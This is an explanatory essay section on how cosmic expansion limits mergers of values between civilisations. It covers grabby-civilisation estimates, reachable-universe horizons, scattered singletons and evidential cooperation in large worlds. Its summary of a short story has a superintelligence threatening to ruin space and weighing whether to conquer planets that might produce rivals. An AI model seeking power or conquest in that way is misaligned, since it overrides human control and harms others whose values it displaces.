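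The first of the model's three parameters describes how quickly the chance of advanced life rises with time. Evolution may have to get through several hard steps, each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. If n is 6, the middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should then appear on long-lived planets in the distant future, which makes humanity surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds empty space around it must have appeared before then.

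The second number is how often grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from today's date, by treating humanity as a typical example of a civilisation that might become grabby. The third is how fast grabby civilisations expand. By this model they already occupy 40–50% of the universe, yet we see none. That is likely only if they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does, which suggests a speed of more than half the speed of light.

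On these estimates, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet a neighbour in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The earliest civilisations get the most space, and later ones fill the gaps. A civilisation's weight in a merger might therefore depend largely on how early its planet happened to produce intelligent life.

The evidence for all this is thin, since nobody has observed another civilisation and the timing comes from a single date. Hanson and colleagues also ignore the clustering of galaxies and simplify the history of cosmic expansion. They note that a more accurate history would roughly triple the effective value of n, and a higher n means smaller civilisations that meet sooner.

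The speed estimate also fails if civilisations hide. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous species may get wiped out, or that intelligent species may keep quiet out of caution. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) describes how even an expanding civilisation could hide, by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it can no longer get ahead of the expansion. If hidden civilisations expand at half the assumed speed, they are half as far apart, and eight times as many fit into the same space. But if humanity is alone, there are no outside partners.

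### What accelerating expansion puts out of reach

Gravity binds our galaxy to the other 54 members of the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding. In the long run, distances between them will double about every 12 billion years. If space were already expanding at that rate, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on, measured in today's distances. It would never get beyond 17.3 billion light years, however long it travelled.

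Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light leaving Earth now can only ever reach galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. About three more become unreachable each year, and in about 150 billion years only the Local Group will still be reachable.

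The limit is tighter for a two-way deal, because a ship or signal can travel at most 8.2 billion light years from home if a reply is to get back. A sphere of that radius is also the largest region in which every place can affect every other place. Two civilisations as far as 33 billion light years apart could meet in the middle, but at that distance news of the meeting would never reach either home.

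Together, the two sources give a rough estimate of how many civilisations could join one chain of mergers. Hanson and colleagues assume about twice as many galaxies per unit of volume as Ord does, so the table uses their galaxy density throughout.

| Region | Radius (light years) | Galaxies | Civilisations, if each has 30 million galaxies | Civilisations, if each has 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
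| Every place can affect every other | 8.2 billion | 4.7 billion | 160 | 47,000 |
| One place can affect all the others | 16.5 billion | 38 billion | 1,300 | 380,000 |

The first row applies to a merger in which all the parents can bargain. The second gives the number of civilisations whose values could ever reach a given place. If blocs of equal size merge in pairs, 160 civilisations need about seven rounds and 47,000 need about fifteen, so the ten doublings described earlier are physically possible.

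The real numbers are probably lower, because bargaining takes time. A delay of 1 billion years loses about 20% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 10 billion years loses about 80%. If the last deal came after 10 billion years, the range in the first row would fall to about 30 to 9,500 civilisations.

The limits also depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. *Cosmological horizons* (2025), a teaching paper, treats the acceleration as established. Ord follows the standard model, in which dark energy has a constant density, but notes that the evidence doesn't yet rule out alternatives. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and a chain of mergers could continue for much longer.

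If the standard model is right, mergers can't bring everything under one goal. The observable universe alone has about 180 times the volume of the region in the first row. Neighbouring blocs would have many parents in common, but blocs more than 33 billion light years apart couldn't have any. Even if every region ended up with a single agent, the agents in different regions would have different goals.

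### One agent whose parts can't confer

The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI in the 60–40 handshake are close together by cosmic standards, with one in our galaxy and the other in Andromeda. Andromeda belongs to the Local Group, so the expansion of the universe will never separate it from us, but a message still takes about 2.5 million years each way. A branch in the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, would wait 100 million years for an answer from us.

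A civilisation with 100,000 galaxies would be about 460 million light years across, and one with 30 million galaxies would be about 3 billion light years across. When two such civilisations met, the branches at the border would have to agree to the merger without consulting the rest. The far side would learn hundreds of millions of years later that it had a new goal. Every branch would therefore need to already have the same rules about which deals to accept.

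Once the branches share a goal, many decisions need no discussion. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) proves this for utility functions that simply add up what happens in each place. If u1j and u2j are the utilities that two parents get from place j, then

w1·U1 + w2·U2 = the sum over all places j of (w1·u1j + w2·u2j)

Each branch can maximise its own bracket without knowing what the others are doing.

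This fails for all-or-nothing goals, such as those of the paperclip and staple AIs that settled their merger by lottery. If each branch tosses its own coin, about half the galaxies go to each product, which is less than the 60% either goal requires. The parents have to toss one coin and give every branch the result before the branches lose contact.

Branches with the same goal may also come to act differently. If the parents disagree about the facts, the weights shift with the evidence, which differs between branches. A branch of Alice and Bob's robot that has seen mostly red cakes would favour Alice, while one that has seen mostly green cakes would favour Bob. Distance would then preserve both parents' values, though in different places.

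Ord expects neighbouring groups of galaxies to have time for hundreds of exchanges before they lose contact. During that time they could correct one another's copying errors, but a war or a harmful ideology could also spread between them. After contact ended, a branch whose values had drifted could not spread them to the others or get help from them. An agent that wanted all its parts to stay in contact could instead gather its matter into one place. Ord's generous upper limit on what it could gather is the matter of about 2 billion galaxies.

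Bostrom's idea of a singleton allows for considerable independence. In a mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the term doesn't imply a single mind and has more to do with global efficiency. Bostrom later added that a moral code could form a singleton if everyone followed it and it enforced itself, for example by requiring agents to favour others who obey it. A scattered agent could work this way as long as its branches were close enough to police their neighbours.

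But a singleton must also be able to stop threats and control its domain, and no branch can do that beyond its horizon. Once the groups of galaxies lose contact, it seems more accurate to say that each has its own singleton. These singletons share an origin and possibly a goal, but nothing that happens in one group can affect the others.

### Coming to terms with a simulated rival

In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly built superintelligence works out that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that an older one would be far stronger and would probably destroy it. The new superintelligence therefore simulates this rival, threatens to ruin large areas of space, and asks for terms.

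The simulated rival replies that it was in the same position when it first woke up, because it also expected to be younger than someone else. Neither can know at the start which will be stronger, so both adopt a policy that the stronger will protect the weaker one's values wherever this requires little sacrifice. They might merge their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker its own star system. This policy gives each of them near-certain survival instead of a 50% chance of losing everything.

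The simulated rival then asks the young superintelligence to protect superintelligences that don't exist yet. Any of these that does come to exist will destroy other superintelligences that would not have spared its creators. The young superintelligence agrees to leave undisturbed every planet that has intelligent life or could develop it.

Readers raised two good objections in the comments. One was that an agent with linear utility would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half, at least if fighting wasted no resources. The other was that a superintelligence already exists when it makes this choice, so nothing it does can affect whether anyone spared its creators. On this view, it should make peace with existing rivals and conquer the planets that might produce new ones. Punishing it for this could also be dangerous, since by then it might have more resources than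 its punisher.

The second objection is strong for an agent that judges its choices only by their effects. The first part of the pact is easier to defend, because a real older rival may turn up. But the young superintelligence can't learn from the simulation what that rival values, so the pact is a promise about how to behave at a future meeting, and the two will still have to settle the weights then.

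If such pacts held, more variety would survive than in Hanson and colleagues' model, where early civilisations prevent later ones from developing in the space they occupy. Under the pacts, new values could still arise on a planet deep inside another civilisation's territory, and some older values would survive unmerged in their own star systems.

### Cooperating without ever meeting

Oesterheld's argument applies even to agents that will never meet. It starts from a game by the writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect, and must reply without talking to one another. A player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2. A player who defects gets $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate, but only $5 if all defect. Yet whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting.

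Now suppose the players know that they think alike. If I decide to cooperate, that is evidence that the others will too. If it raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 13.2 percentage points, I can expect about $5 more from them, which makes up for the $5 I gave up. With any stronger link, I should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

A very large universe probably contains many agents that reason about such problems the way we do. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. It could achieve 1 more unit for its own goal, or 100 units for distant agents that value art and happiness. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world full of art could reduce a lot of suffering by giving up a little art. If their decisions are linked, each does better by helping the other's cause. The agents I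 help don't need to be able to help me, as long as my choice is evidence about what others who can help me will choose.

#### Why everyone should use the same weights

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a compromise between these agents should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Oesterheld argues that the weights should be the same for everyone. Suppose two agents in similar positions each give their own goal a weight of 0.6 and the other's 0.4. Each can produce 10 units for itself or 14 for the other. Each values its own 10 units at 6 and the other's 14 at 5.6, so both help themselves and get 10. With equal weights, each would help the other and both would get 14.

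Oesterheld is moderately confident that biased weights always waste gains like this, but offers no formal proof. It is also unclear what the common weights should be. Scoring everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and adding the scores could leave a millionaire worse off for cooperating with a beggar, so the millionaire would have no reason to join. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but these may not exist. For example, if three people with linear utility share two kinds of cake, each kind goes to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, so at least one person gets nothing unless there is a tie.

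Agents must also commit to the compromise early, because an agent who learned that their region was especially good at serving other agents' goals might want to leave. If all agents could leave after learning such things, much of the expected gain would disappear.

#### Does a choice count as evidence about strangers?

The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, agents consider only what their actions cause, so I should defect, because my letter has no effect on anyone else's. Under evidential decision theory, agents choose the action with the best expected outcome, treating their own choice as evidence about other people.

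A standard objection is that this confuses evidence of a good outcome with a cause of it. Suppose a gene makes people want chewing gum and also makes them ill. Not chewing gum may be a sign that someone lacks the gene, but it doesn't prevent the illness. Oesterheld sees an important difference, because in Hofstadter's game the players' reasoning links their choices.

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that causal decision theorists won't cooperate with agents they can't interact with, so those agents would be foolish to cooperate with them. But if two separated agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would have wanted them to cooperate with each other. A merged agent is in the ancestor's position before it sends out its branches, so it can build them to cooperate whichever decision theory is correct. This doesn't apply to civilisations that evolved separately, because they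 have no such ancestor.

Even under evidential decision theory, the link between my choices and those of distant agents may be too weak. Perhaps my choices are evidence only about near-copies of me, which mostly share my values and so have little to trade. Oesterheld answers that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, and that weak links are enough if there are many agents. If a billion agents each become 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate when I do, I can expect 10 million more cooperators. This calculation is correct, but it assumes that some link exists, and there is little direct evidence about how an alien's decision relates to a human's.

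#### Guessing what distant agents want

Cooperators also have to know whom they are helping and how to help them. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values, since similar pressures may operate elsewhere. Acting on the resulting guesses about others' values could still turn out badly. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one small part of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that replays a single pleasant experience forever.

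Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than this, and that a guess doesn't have to fit any particular species. If the values of evolved beings form a continuum, a guess that misses one civilisation may suit another, but if they form small, widely separated clusters, even a close guess may help nobody.

To cooperate, agents must care about what happens in distant places, and others must be able to improve those places for them. Some agents can't be helped in this way. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies can't exist under our laws of physics.

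Goals that need coordination are harder still. In Oesterheld's adaptation of another of Hofstadter's games, 20 people win a prize only if exactly five of them send a letter. If they can't communicate, their best strategy is for each to send one with a probability of one quarter, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If each had a different number from 1 to 20, they could all guess that numbers 1 to 5 should send letters. Unlike strangers across the universe, branches of a merged agent can receive such numbers before they separate.

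The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. It lists later work such as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), but says the topic is not currently a research priority for the organisation.

If Oesterheld is right, agents far beyond one another's horizons could all pursue the same goal without ever merging. That would make their goals more uniform than physical mergers could, but it wouldn't necessarily make the universe look the same everywhere. Agents would produce art in regions well suited to it and concentrate on relieving suffering where there was a lot of it. A value that had lost almost all its weight in its local pool might be well satisfied in a distant region where satisfying it took few resources.

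However, the compromise would leave out many values, including those of causal decision theorists and of agents that care only about their own region. A value's support across the universe would depend partly on how its holders reason about strangers, which may have little to do with what they value.
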